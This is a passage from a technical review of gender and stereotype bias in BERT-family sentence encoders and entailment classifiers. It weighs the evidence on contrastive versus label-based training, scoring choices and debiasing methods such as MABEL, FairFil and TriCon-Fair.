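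The plots are weak evidence about stereotypes. Separating "aunt" from "uncle" is correct knowledge, and placing carpenters near plumbers is harmless. Stereotypes would show up in which side of the line each profession falls on, but Luo and Glass do not count the professions on each side.

Another, simpler explanation for the classifier's scattered points is that it was trained to judge statements containing two sentences, and that training did not require similar single sentences to have nearby vectors. The classifier still identifies the gender of 99.3% of the nouns when given both sentences. A stereotype could likewise affect its judgement of a pair without showing up in a plot of single sentences.

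### What each comparison changes

The fairness table allows four comparisons among the BERT models, and each changes something different:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Professions | StereoSet, between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised to supervised SimCSE | Starting model, bi-encoder, contrastive loss | Training pairs, hard negatives | 68.8 to 30.5 | 81.4 to 80.7 |
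| Supervised SimCSE to continuous classifier | Starting model, use of MNLI | Loss, architecture, output, neutral pairs, SNLI | 30.5 to 68.6 | 80.7 to 97.0 |
| BERT's NSP score to continuous classifier | Starting model, cross-encoder | Further training on NLI labels, output | 91.3 to 68.6 | 93.4 to 97.0 |
| Continuous to discrete scoring | The whole trained model | Scoring | 68.6 to 98.4 | 97.0 to 96.9 |

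The comparison of supervised SimCSE with the classifier is the best evidence for attributing the difference in bias to the loss. Both models were trained on human-written NLI pairs. If that text reduced stereotypes by itself, supervised SimCSE should be fairer than the unsupervised version, which wasn't trained on it. But supervised SimCSE is usually the most biased model, so the classifiers' fairness must depend on how they use the text in training, not on the text alone.

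The training data differed, however. Gao and colleagues trained supervised SimCSE on both SNLI and MNLI without the neutral pairs, whereas the classifier was trained on all three labels in MNLI. MNLI has about 400,000 pairs divided evenly among the labels, so roughly 130,000 of the classifier's training examples were neutral. The classifier might be fairer because it was trained to predict the neutral label, and a similarity model might also improve if trained with suitable neutral examples.

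Unsupervised and supervised SimCSE use almost the same contrastive loss, but the BERT version's profession fairness is 38 points lower with supervised training. The similarity loss alone therefore does not determine the amount of bias. Changing the training pairs made as large a difference as switching from supervised SimCSE to the classifier.

Supervised SimCSE may also appear more biased because it distinguishes gender better. Gender recognition rises from 64% for BERT to 86% for unsupervised SimCSE and 97% for supervised SimCSE, while profession fairness falls from 91 to 69 to 31. The three RoBERTa models follow the same pattern. Contrastive training might therefore reveal associations that BERT already had, since an encoder that barely distinguishes "aunt" from "uncle" can't consistently associate "nurse" with "aunt".

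The continuous classifiers break this pattern, which is one of the strongest results in favour of Luo and Glass. Better recognition of gender doesn't have to bring stronger stereotypes about jobs. The BERT classifier identifies the gender of every noun and still scores 68.6 on professions, 38 points above supervised SimCSE. The RoBERTa classifier and supervised SimCSE built on RoBERTa both recognise 99.3% of the nouns, but the classifier is 45 points fairer.

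StereoSet's between-sentence items also support them. The three encoders that start from BERT have similar language model scores on these items, with 88.3 for the continuous classifier, 90.4 for unsupervised SimCSE and 91.6 for supervised SimCSE. The classifier's fairness score is 97.0, compared with 81.4 for unsupervised and 80.7 for supervised SimCSE. A 16-point gap in fairness corresponds to an 8-point gap in the stereotype score, far more than the 0.7-point standard deviation that Aribandi and colleagues found between identical training runs of BERT. These items also use StereoSet's original sentences, without the awkward "what" that replaces the blank in the within-sentence items.

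Architecture remains a confound in every comparison of SimCSE with an entailment classifier. SimCSE has to compress everything it associates with nurses into one vector, whereas the classifier processes both sentences together and can check whether the premise contains any information about gender. This difference alone could make the classifier fairer, regardless of the training loss.

BERT's NSP score partly avoids this problem, because NSP also reads two sentences together. Compared with that score, entailment training raised fairness by 3.5 points on StereoSet's between-sentence items, but lowered it by 2.4 points on the within-sentence items, 22 points on emotions and 23 points on professions. The last two drops are hard to interpret, since pretrained BERT recognises the gender of only 64% of the nouns.

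Testing two more models would separate the effect of architecture from that of the training loss. The first is Sentence-BERT, a bi-encoder trained on NLI labels, which Luo and Glass mention but do not test. The second is a cross-encoder trained on human similarity ratings. If the cross-encoder were as biased as SimCSE, the case against similarity training would be much stronger.

### How much depends on discrete scoring

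Switching from continuous to discrete scoring doesn't change the classifier, so any change in fairness comes from the scoring. For BERT, the switch raises profession fairness by 30 points and emotion fairness by 22. Profession fairness rises by 8 points for RoBERTa and 17 for DeBERTa. On the between-sentence items, the change is at most about 3 points.

On professions, the BERT classifier's advantage over unsupervised SimCSE comes entirely from this step. With continuous scoring the two are nearly tied, at 68.6 and 68.8. On StereoSet's within-sentence items, the RoBERTa classifier scores below unsupervised SimCSE, 78.5 against 82.7. The RoBERTa result is a weak counterexample, because unsupervised SimCSE built on RoBERTa prefers a related option on those items only 59% of the time, close to chance, while the classifier does so 92% of the time.

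Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, entailment classifiers with continuous scoring are fairer than supervised SimCSE in all eight comparisons. They are fairer than unsupervised SimCSE in six, tied in one and behind in one. Luo and Glass's main result therefore holds in direction without discrete scoring, but the classifiers' scores are no longer near-perfect. Gordon wrote in a news report that the entailment model had iCAT scores above 90%. This is true of the DeBERTa classifier with discrete scoring, but with continuous scoring its four scores range from 81 to 89.

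Discrete scoring is a reasonable choice for software that acts on the label. If a program checks whether a CV entails a claim about gender and the label is neutral for both men and women, a small difference in the underlying probabilities has no effect unless the program ranks candidates by them.

However, the test treats SimCSE and the classifiers unequally, because Luo and Glass discretized only the classifiers' outputs. One could also divide cosines into three bands, counting anything from 0.3 to 0.8 as neutral. An encoder that gives the nurse sentence a cosine of 0.62 with "woman" and 0.55 with "man" would then produce a tie, and its fairness score would rise without any change to its embeddings. The gender recognition test could show whether the encoder still linked aunts to women when its cosines were banded this way.

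DeBERTa's results are the best argument for using labels. With discrete scoring, its classifier recognises 97.5% of gendered nouns and scores 97.5 for profession fairness. Its labels distinguish "aunt", which implies a gender, from "nurse", which doesn't. This is the behaviour Luo and Glass set out to obtain, but without a DeBERTa version of SimCSE, it is unclear how much of it is due to the starting model.

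### Ties and a model that always answers "neutral"

Luo and Glass do not say how they scored ties, but they most likely gave each one half a point on the gender recognition test. The test has 142 nouns, so a whole number of correct answers can give 74.65% (106 nouns) or 75.35% (107 nouns), but not the discrete BERT classifier's 75.00%, which is 106.5 nouns. DeBERTa's 97.53% also corresponds, within rounding, to 138.5 nouns.

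This makes it possible to estimate the number of ties. With continuous scoring, the BERT classifier ranks the correct gender first for all 142 nouns. If its labels never reverse that order, every lost point comes from a tie. Its loss of 35.5 points then means 71 ties, or half the nouns. For each of those nouns, the classifier gave "the person is masculine" and "the person is feminine" the same label, even though the noun specifies the gender. The same calculation gives about 30 ties for RoBERTa and seven for DeBERTa.

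The BERT classifier's 98.4 on professions is less impressive because its labels are too coarse to register gender in half of the cases where gender is part of a word's meaning, so they probably miss many stereotypes too. Luo and Glass acknowledge that discrete scoring "blurs the selective bias" that the recognition test requires. Their combined iCAT score penalizes this problem. On professions, the BERT classifier's iCAT score is 73.8 with discrete scoring and 68.6 with continuous scoring, so the gain from discrete scoring shrinks from 30 points to 5.

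When each tie counts as half a point, the fairness score equals 100 minus the gap between the percentage of comparisons that favour men and the percentage that favour women. A model whose labels favour neither gender in 95% of comparisons can't score below 95, even if all the other comparisons follow the stereotype. Any classifier that often predicts neutral can therefore easily get a high discrete score.

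The rule for ties seems to be different for StereoSet. Discrete scoring gives a higher language model score than continuous scoring for all three classifiers on both kinds of items. For BERT on the between-sentence items, the score rises from 88.3 to 98.3. If each tie earned half a point, a score of 98.3 would allow ties in at most 3.5% of comparisons. That seems too few for a model with three labels, because a sentence unrelated to the context is usually neutral, and so are many related ones. Luo and Glass may have counted ties in the model's favour, or left them out.

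The choice matters a great deal for a model that labels everything neutral and so understands nothing:

| Treatment of ties | Language model or gender recognition score | Fairness score | iCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No point for either option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a point for each option | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Full point against an unrelated option, half a point between stereotype and anti-stereotype | 100 | 100 | 100 |
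| Leave ties out | undefined | undefined | undefined |

On the gender tests, such a model would almost certainly score 50, which is below every discrete classifier in the study. On StereoSet, it might score anywhere from 0 to 100. The discrete StereoSet results are hard to trust until the rule is clear. Reporting the share of ties next to each score would remove most of the doubt.

### The pretrained baselines

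Luo and Glass say that all their baselines, which include RoBERTa, were pretrained with NSP. But *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists the removal of NSP among its main changes to BERT. Training without NSP had matched or slightly improved performance on other tasks. In one comparison, accuracy on MNLI was 84.0% with NSP and 84.7% without it.

RoBERTa therefore has no trained layer for judging whether one sentence follows another. A program that computes an NSP score with it would have to add such a layer with arbitrary weights. The results fit this explanation. RoBERTa gets the gender right for 81 of the 142 nouns (57%), where guessing would get about 71. On StereoSet's within-sentence items, it prefers the unrelated option 68% of the time. An arbitrary layer could easily produce a consistent but meaningless preference like this, because it applies the same weights to every sentence.

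RoBERTa's fairness scores of 96.8 and 96.0 on StereoSet are therefore very weak evidence about its stereotypes and can't serve as a baseline for measuring what SimCSE's training added. DeBERTa's near-perfect 99.7 is also suspect, because the model identifies the gender of only 76 nouns.

BERT is the only baseline with a properly trained NSP layer, and it gets 91 nouns right, clearly more than chance. It also prefers the related option on 79% of StereoSet's between-sentence items. On those items, fairness drops from 93.4 for BERT to 81.4 for unsupervised SimCSE. This is reasonable evidence that SimCSE is more stereotyped than BERT's own sentence judgements. However, the comparison also replaces a cross-encoder with a bi-encoder, so it doesn't show that contrastive training caused the difference.

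Differences between the BERT and RoBERTa groups are even harder to explain, because the pretraining corpus is the same only within each group. Liu and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa on over 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT, and added news articles, stories and web pages linked from Reddit.

### Errors in the results table

Three iCAT scores in Luo and Glass's table, including the RoBERTa score of 16.14, are far from what their components give:

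| Model and test | Reported iCAT | iCAT from its components |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, StereoSet within sentence | 16.14 | 31.14 |
| RoBERTa, StereoSet between sentences | 45.95 | 54.95 |
| BERT classifier, emotions, continuous | 48.20 | 72.89 |

A fourth, DeBERTa's profession score, is listed as 39.56, but its components give 39.36. Luo and Glass left all four unchanged in the version published at the EACL conference in May 2023.

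These look like copying errors, and at least one is almost certainly in the iCAT column rather than in the components. Luo and Glass write that the only baseline to beat the BERT classifier on emotions was supervised SimCSE built on RoBERTa, which scored 76.15. That is true if the classifier scored 72.89, whereas a score of 48.20 would put it behind four baselines.

The corrections barely change the models' ranking. RoBERTa still has the lowest iCAT score on both parts of StereoSet. On emotions, the BERT classifier now does slightly better with continuous scoring (72.89) than with discrete scoring (71.22), instead of much worse. The text contains a similar error, giving the DeBERTa classifier's improvement over pretrained DeBERTa on the within-sentence items as 25% when the scores, 91.16 and 76.00, differ by only 15 points.

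### Limits and later work

Luo and Glass tested models with about 350 million parameters and note that larger models might behave differently. They also say they did not trace the learned bias to its source in the pretraining corpora. This limit matters for their conclusion, because attributing the bias to the training objective requires ruling out other sources.

No published study appears to have repeated their comparison with SimCSE. In the closest follow-up, *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) cite the 2023 result and train nine BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on MNLI. They test stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people that members of those communities had reported. In one item, the premise is either "Sarah is pansexual" or "Sarah is straight", and the hypothesis is "Sarah lacks moral fiber". The correct label is neutral in both cases.

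Their basic measure resembles continuous scoring. It counts how often the premise about the minority group gets the higher probability of entailment, so 50% is neutral. The nine models scored between 51% and 73%, with the two RoBERTa models highest. On Luo and Glass's scale, 73% is a fairness score of about 53. These models were trained on the same dataset and labels as Luo and Glass's classifiers, so entailment training does not guarantee fair rankings. The study tested no sentence encoder, so it does not show whether SimCSE would have done better or worse.

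Felkner and colleagues also tried seven other ways of turning the three probabilities into a bias score. Some used fixed thresholds, and two used only the most likely labels. Just five of the 28 pairs of measures had an R² above 0.5 across models. Neither label-based measure agreed this well with the basic ranking. A model may therefore look fair by its labels but biased by its probabilities, as Luo and Glass's BERT classifier does on professions.

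*Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) proposes a more careful way to use labels. It sorts test pairs into three groups by the type of stereotype they should trigger, and measures how often a model predicts entailment, contradiction and neutral in each group. This is meant to separate biased answers from ordinary inference errors, and in the paper's own evaluation it measured bias more accurately than a baseline. In contrast, Luo and Glass's discrete scoring keeps only the order of two labels, so it treats entailment against neutral the same as entailment against contradiction.

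## Experiments that change the training pairs or the loss

SimCSE and an entailment classifier differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of the loss alone. Several research groups have used contrastive losses to retrain BERT or to train a small network on top of it, and some changed the pairs or one term of the loss at a time. Most wanted to make the encoder fairer rather than to explain bias, but their results are relevant to both goals.

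### Gender-swapped training data

Most of these experiments use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training sentence with the gender words swapped. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defined the method and applied it with a dictionary of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". If a corpus contains both versions of every sentence, "nurse" appears equally often with "he" and "she", so neither pronoun has a higher PMI with it. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued the pretraining of BERT, RoBERTa and two related models on text balanced this way.

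Swapping word by word causes errors. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so a program that always chooses "his" turns "The man thanked her" into "The woman thanked his". *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese language models, found errors in 25.5% of a sample of 200 swapped sentences.

### How MABEL trains an encoder

He and colleagues built MABEL from about 134,000 entailment pairs in SNLI and MNLI, all with a gender word in at least one of the two sentences. They swapped genders with a short list that includes "man" and "woman", "son" and "daughter", and "John" and "Mary". Here is an invented pair, with the copy that the list would produce:

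| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman is repairing her car | A woman is working on a car |
| Swapped | A man is repairing his car | A man is working on a car |

Write pᵢ and hᵢ for the embeddings of an original premise and hypothesis, and p̂ᵢ and ĥᵢ for those of the swapped copies. The contrastive loss for the original pair is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, hᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(pᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) + exp(cos(pᵢ, ĥⱼ)/τ) ) ],

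and the swapped pair adds a matching term, with p̂ᵢ and ĥᵢ in the numerator. This is SimCSE's loss with more candidates. The sum includes ĥᵢ, so "A man is working on a car" is a negative for "A woman is repairing her car". The contrastive loss therefore trains the encoder to keep men and women apart when both sentences state a gender. If the hypothesis has no gender word, its copy is identical, and He and colleagues leave the duplicate out.

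The alignment loss is the part that targets bias:

L_align = (1/m) Σᵢ ( cos(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ) − cos(pᵢ, hᵢ) )²,

where m is the number of original pairs in the batch. If the sentences about the woman have a cosine of 0.80 and those about the man 0.90, the pair contributes 0.01. Nothing in this formula requires the woman's sentence to be close to the man's. It only requires the two premises to be equally close to their own hypotheses. The effect on stereotypes is clearest when the hypothesis names a job and no gender. "A female nurse is checking her patient" and "A male nurse is checking his patient" both entail "A nurse is at work", and the encoder pays a penalty if one premise is closer to that hypothesis than the other.

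A third term, masked-word prediction, keeps the model able to fill in blanks. The total loss is 0.95 times the contrastive term, plus 0.05 times the alignment term, plus 0.1 times the masked-word term.

### MABEL, SimCSE and BERT on Bias-NLI

He et al. compared MABEL with supervised SimCSE on Bias-NLI, where neutral is always the correct answer. They first trained each encoder on SNLI's labels, either by fine-tuning all its weights or by freezing them and training only a new linear layer on top. The frozen MABEL encoder in this table had been trained without a masked-word loss.

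| Encoder | Fine-tuned, fraction neutral | Fine-tuned, neutral above 0.7 | Frozen, fraction neutral | Frozen, neutral above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.879 | 0.798 | 0.512 | 0.239 |
| Supervised SimCSE | 0.951 | 0.839 | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| MABEL | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.710 |

SimCSE is less biased than BERT in every Bias-NLI column, whereas Luo and Glass found supervised SimCSE more biased than BERT on most of their tests. The two results are compatible because the tests use the encoder differently. Luo and Glass compared SimCSE's embeddings directly, while Bias-NLI tests each encoder after it has been turned into an inference model. A classifier trained on labels can ignore an association that would affect cosine similarity.

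SimCSE's lead over BERT after fine-tuning is also uncertain. It leads by 0.072 in fraction neutral, but BERT's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 over three runs. The average probability of neutral is only slightly higher for SimCSE, at 0.830 compared with 0.799 for BERT. The gap between the frozen models is much larger, but He and colleagues took BERT's frozen scores from Dev and colleagues instead of rerunning the test. When they added masked-word prediction to SimCSE, its frozen score fell from 0.792 to 0.551, close to BERT's. MABEL still scored 0.837 with the same addition.

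He et al. asked whether MABEL does well on Bias-NLI simply because it has already trained on NLI data. Their control was SimCSE, which had trained on entailment pairs without the swaps or the alignment loss. SimCSE achieves 69% of MABEL's improvement over BERT in fraction neutral after fine-tuning, and 82% in the frozen setting. On the stricter thresholds in the table, it achieves 24% and 59%. Earlier training on NLI data could account for much of MABEL's advantage, but probably not all of it.

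Exposure to NLI data is a more convincing explanation of SimCSE's lead in the frozen setting, where BERT's weights have never been trained on such data. After fine-tuning, BERT has also been trained on the SNLI labels, and SimCSE's only additional exposure is its earlier NLI training.

A model could also score well by answering "neutral" too often. MABEL's inference ability seems intact, because after fine-tuning on MNLI it reaches 84.5% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 84.3% for BERT. He and colleagues did not test it on words like "matriarch", for which "neutral" would be the wrong answer.

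### Changing the positive pairs

The most useful experiment for separating the effects of the data and the loss is by He and colleagues, who kept MABEL's three loss terms and changed the source of the positive pairs. The stereotype and language model scores below are from StereoSet's gender items, and the last column shows the fraction of Bias-NLI pairs the model labels neutral after fine-tuning.

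| Positive pairs | Number of pairs | Language model score | Stereotype score | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI entailment | 134,000 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 0.983 |
| SNLI entailment | 113,000 | 84.1 | 58.9 | 0.973 |
| MNLI entailment | 21,500 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 0.927 |
| SNLI neutral | 127,000 | 82.8 | 58.9 | 0.945 |
| SNLI contradiction | 127,000 | 76.9 | 58.0 | 0.723 |
| Quora duplicate questions | 23,900 | 76.9 | 57.9 | 0.938 |
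| Machine-translated paraphrases | 1.3 million | 79.3 | 57.8 | 0.783 |
| Same sentence, different dropout | not given | 78.4 | 57.3 | 0.809 |

(The 0.927 for MNLI is probably a misprint. He and colleagues also report that the probability of neutral exceeded 0.5 for 97.1% of the same pairs, and neutral must be the most likely label for all of those.)

The fraction neutral ranges from 0.723 to 0.983, although the loss is the same throughout. SNLI's contradictions come from the same crowd workers and photo captions as its entailments, yet training the encoder to treat contradictions as similar gives a score well below BERT's 0.879. Training on Quora questions, which have no NLI labels, gives 0.938. Earlier exposure to SNLI's text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score, which depends more on what the encoder learned to treat as a match.

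Dropout pairs, which unsupervised SimCSE uses, gave 0.809. Going by MABEL's formulas, this may be because both members of a positive pair are the same sentence, so their cosine is close to 1 for the original and for the swapped copy, and the alignment loss has almost nothing to equalise. But the swapped copy still serves as a negative, which pushes "The woman is tired" away from "The man is tired".

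The ranking is different on StereoSet, where dropout pairs do slightly better than SNLI entailment. All eight stereotype scores lie between 55.7 and 58.9, below BERT's 60.3. He and colleagues took these scores from the model's predictions for a masked word, which depend less on how the encoder arranges whole sentences. He, Xia and colleagues report in the MABEL code repository that the stereotype score also fell from 63.2 to 56.8 for the larger BERT, and from 66.3 to 60.1 and from 66.8 to 61.3 for two sizes of RoBERTa.

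### Removing parts of the loss

He and colleagues also kept the pairs and removed one term of the loss at a time:

| Model | Language model score | Stereotype score | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 60.3 | 0.879 |
| MABEL | 84.6 | 56.2 | 0.983 |
| MABEL without the alignment loss | 85.0 | 57.3 | 0.890 |
| MABEL without the contrastive loss | 84.9 | 57.2 | 0.884 |
| MABEL without masked-word prediction | 55.8 | 51.1 | 0.976 |

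Contrastive training on gender-balanced entailment pairs scores about the same as BERT on Bias-NLI without the alignment loss, and the alignment loss does no better without the contrastive loss. The score improves only when both are used, perhaps because equal similarities mean little in an encoder that compares sentences badly. The stereotype score of 51.1 in the last row reflects near-random choices, because retraining the encoder made its original word-prediction layer useless.

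The form of the alignment loss also matters. When He and colleagues used a contrastive loss to pull each sentence towards its own swapped copy, the fraction neutral in the frozen setting was 0.737 instead of 0.853. When they tried to maximise the cosine between the two copies directly, the fraction fell to 0.318, lower than BERT's 0.512. Making men's and women's sentences equally close to a third sentence therefore worked better than pulling them towards each other. The cosine result is weak evidence, however, because the printed formula has a minus sign that rewards similar premises but penalises similar hypotheses.

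### Where MABEL looks no better, or worse

On SEAT, which compares cosines between template sentences, MABEL appears more biased than BERT. Its average absolute effect size is 0.499, compared with 0.354 for BERT, and it scores higher than BERT on five of the six gender tests. MABEL's scores vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.090 for the average and up to 0.488 for a single test. The gap is still hard to dismiss because SEAT is the only one of these bias tests that measures cosines. He et al. have good evidence that MABEL is a fairer starting point for an inference model, but they don't have good evidence that a search engine ranking by its cosines would be fairer.

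They also drew t-SNE plots of gendered and neutral words, averaging each word's embedding over several template sentences. In BERT's plot, "science" and "technology" are closer to "man", and "art" and "literature" are closer to "woman". SimCSE moves the gendered words away from the neutral ones, but splits the gendered words into a male and a female cluster. MABEL also moves the gendered words away from the neutral ones, and brings "man" and "woman" closer together. He and colleagues call SimCSE's split undesirable but, as with Luo and Glass's plots, the split is evidence of bias only if it leaves words like "science" closer to one cluster than the other. A t-SNE plot can't establish this, because it preserves near neighbours much better than distances between clusters.

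MABEL's benefit in applications depends on the task. In one test, the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about two people with different jobs. BERT scores 32.8 points higher when the answer fits a stereotype than when it contradicts one, and MABEL reduces this gap to 23.7. On sentences where grammar alone determines the answer, the gap falls from 12.5 to 3.4. The gain is smaller for predicting people's occupations from their biographies, where the typical gap between men and women within an occupation falls only from 0.144 to 0.132. MABEL also preserves general ability, averaging 82.0 on eight language tasks, against 81.8 for BERT.

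### Treating a sentence and its swapped copy as a match

In *FairFil*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) left BERT unchanged and trained a one-layer network, the filter, to transform its embeddings. Each positive pair is a sentence and a copy with the gender words swapped, such as "He is good at playing his basketball" and "She is good at playing her basketball". An optional second loss term reduces the information the filtered embedding carries about the gender word. They trained the filter on 183,060 sentences from film reviews, Reddit and other sources.

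BERT's average SEAT effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.179 with the contrastive loss alone and to 0.150 with the second term added. The filter also lowered scores after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, by 1.1 percentage points on film reviews (92.7 to 91.6), 1.1 points on judging grammar and 0.5 points on matching questions to answers.

He and colleagues rebuilt FairFil without the second term because Cheng and colleagues had not released their code. Their version also did well on SEAT, at 0.188. But its fraction neutral on Bias-NLI was 0.883 after fine-tuning, almost the same as BERT's, and 0.318 in the frozen setting. SEAT and Bias-NLI rank FairFil and MABEL in opposite orders. One reason may be that SEAT measures the same kind of cosine similarity that FairFil's training changes, while an inference test also requires details that the filter discards.

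In *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024) retrained all of BERT with a simpler loss, the distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its swapped copy. Despite the title, this loss has no negatives, so an encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same embedding. To prevent this, they alternated it with masked-word prediction for 400,000 steps.

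To test the result, they inserted job titles into neutral sentences and trained a model to predict from the embeddings how stereotypically male or female people had rated each job. They did this once with a linear model and once with a small neural network, because a network can find patterns that a linear model misses. These are the shares of the variation in ratings that each model recovered, calculated from its error relative to always guessing the average:

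| Encoder | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76% | 91% |
| BERT with Null-It-Out | 20% | 89% |
| BERT retrained on contrastive word pairs | 19% | 19% |

Null-It-Out, an earlier method, removes the directions a linear classifier can use. After it was applied, the linear model could not recover the stereotypes, but the neural network still recovered almost all of them. With the retrained encoder, neither model could recover them. In a related test, a neural network's accuracy at labelling jobs as male or female dropped from 99.84% to 83.75%, barely above the 83.33% it would get by labelling every job "male".

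When Kenneweg and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on other tasks, some of the information came back, even though they kept the debiasing loss. The neural network recovered 57% of the variation after fine-tuning on film reviews, but only 3% after fine-tuning on questions and answers. Accuracy on three tasks fell by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

Both methods risk erasing legitimate information about gender. The distance loss is lowest when an encoder gives "The boy is ill" and "The girl is ill" the same embedding. Neither study tested whether its encoder still linked words like "aunt" to women, so the scores don't show whether training removed only a stereotype or gender information in general.

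Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, tried to keep that knowledge. They had a language model write a male, a female and a neutral version of each sentence, then trained BERT to place the male and female versions at the same distance from the neutral one. Another term in the loss held the neutral embedding in place. When Google's Gemini wrote the versions, the larger BERT's stereotype score on gender fell from 59.7 to 54.9, and its language model score fell from 86.3 to 82.9.

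They also compared this data with word-list swaps under the same loss. In a search test where half of the results should favour men, BERT was off by 0.16 on average. Training on word-list swaps raised this error to 0.29, while training on Gemini's versions lowered it to 0.11. RoBERTa's error stayed at 0.16 with word-list swaps and fell to 0.10 with Gemini's versions. Poor swaps can therefore undo the benefit of a loss designed for fairness. Only 83.4% of Gemini's triples passed a check of their gender words.

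### Adding a stereotype as a negative

*TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a swapped positive with a biased negative. It uses pairs from CrowS-Pairs, each made of two nearly identical sentences that mention different social groups. The more stereotypical sentence is the starting point and the other is its positive. A language model writes the negative, which also reinforces a stereotype but changes something central, such as the person's profession.

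With s₊ and s₋ for the cosines of the positive and negative pairs, σ for the logistic function and β for a weight, the loss is

−log σ((s₊ − 0.5)/0.05) − β log(1 − σ((s₋ − 0.2)/0.05)).

The two terms in this loss act independently, whereas in SimCSE's loss, how hard training pushes a negative away depends on all the other candidates. A positive with a cosine of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, but at 0.6 the loss is only 0.13, so training has little effect on pairs that are well past the threshold. Lyu and colleagues also added a masked-word loss, as He and colleagues had done.

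The smaller BERT's stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 60.3 to 55.7 for gender and from 59.7 to 57.1 for religion, but hardly changed for race (57.0 to 56.8). The language model score fell from 84.2 to 82.9. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on MNLI and on film reviews. GPT-2 improved more on gender, from 62.7 to 55.4.

To isolate the effect of the biased negative, Lyu and colleagues replaced the triplet loss with a pairwise contrastive loss. The gender score was 57.1, so most of the improvement over BERT remained. The other figures for this comparison are unreliable. The full model's language model score is 84.17 in the text, which is the original BERT's score, but 82.89 in the main results. Lyu and colleagues also trained on one stereotype benchmark and tested on another, without measuring cosines or inference, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends beyond benchmarks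 of this type.

### What the encoder learns to call similar

Contrastive training can also make stereotypes more prominent. *IndiCASA* (2025), which presents a set of sentences about social groups in India, fine-tuned an encoder to tell stereotypes from anti-stereotypes as a way to measure bias. The embeddings of the two classes were intermixed before training and formed separate clusters afterwards. This method differs from FairFil mainly in its choice of sentence pairs, since FairFil's contrastive loss brings "he" and "she" versions of a sentence together.

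A contrastive loss can therefore raise or lower bias, depending on which pairs it treats as similar. Luo and Glass's own results for the two versions of SimCSE fit this. Their claim that similarity objectives cause bias is too broad, but it is still plausible that similarity training on pairs that nobody has balanced tends to preserve or strengthen the associations in BERT and in those pairs.

None of these studies runs the test of the loss that the dispute requires, which is to train one encoder contrastively and another on labels, using the same pairs, and compare their cosines. He and colleagues came close when they trained a BERT on NLI labels as a baseline for general language ability. It averaged 82.1 on that measure, but they reported no SEAT or StereoSet scores for it.

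## Whether inference models stereotype too

If Luo and Glass are right that training on entailment labels removes stereotypes, an NLI model should predict "neutral" when the premise names an occupation and the hypothesis names a gender. Other researchers had already tested this, and many of the models they tested predicted a different label most of the time.

### Occupations and genders

Dev and colleagues trained three classifiers on SNLI and ran them on Bias-NLI. The first used GloVe vectors, the second used ELMo (an early language model whose word vectors depend on context), and the third was BERT. The table gives the share of pairs that each model labelled neutral. For gender, it also gives the share where the probability of neutral exceeded 0.7.

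| Classifier | Gender, fraction neutral | Gender, neutral above 0.7 | Nationality, fraction neutral | Religion, fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.394 | 0.114 | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| ELMo | 0.391 | 0.063 | 0.776 | 0.651 |
| BERT | 0.397 | 0.209 | not tested | not tested |

On gender, all three models score only slightly above the 0.33 expected from guessing, although they label 87% to 90% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Dev and colleagues argue that this gap shows the failures are more than ordinary model error. Their argument is incomplete, because the two sentences in each template pair differ by a single word, unlike most SNLI pairs, and a model could do badly on them for reasons unrelated to gender. The most extreme errors, however, follow stereotypes. The GloVe classifier gave a probability of 0.98 that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady, and 0.99 that a secretary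 who budgeted for a laptop is not a gentleman.

Removing the direction between "he" and "she" from BERT's input vectors, both during training on SNLI and at test time, raised the fraction neutral from 0.397 to 0.526, while SNLI accuracy stayed at 90.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered the fraction neutral to 0.296. Some of the non-neutral answers therefore depend on gender information from pretraining that BERT did not learn to ignore from the entailment labels. The remaining errors could come from either BERT or SNLI. Removing the gender direction may also discard useful information, since after the same operation on GloVe, a classifier no longer inferred that a matriarch is a woman.

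The absolute scores are uncertain. The MABEL paper (He et al.) also tested BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and reported a fraction neutral of 0.879 on Bias-NLI, more than twice the figure here. Comparing Bias-NLI scores across papers is unsafe when two tests of the same pretrained model differ this much.

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021) used more natural premises. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and BART, a related model trained to repair damaged text, separately on SNLI and MNLI. From each training dataset they built 1,900 test premises that mention one of 38 occupations and no gender, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park". Another 3,800 came from datasets the models had not seen. They paired each premise with two hypotheses, "This text speaks of a female profession" and the same sentence with "male", or close variants of these.

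The next table shows the results on the 1,900 premises from each model's training dataset. The gap is the average difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities of entailment, in percentage points. The other columns show how often the model gave the higher probability to the hypothesis whose gender matches the stereotype.

| Model and training data | Gap | All occupations | Male occupations | Female occupations |
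|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 43.0 | 70.1% | 98.2% | 37.2% |
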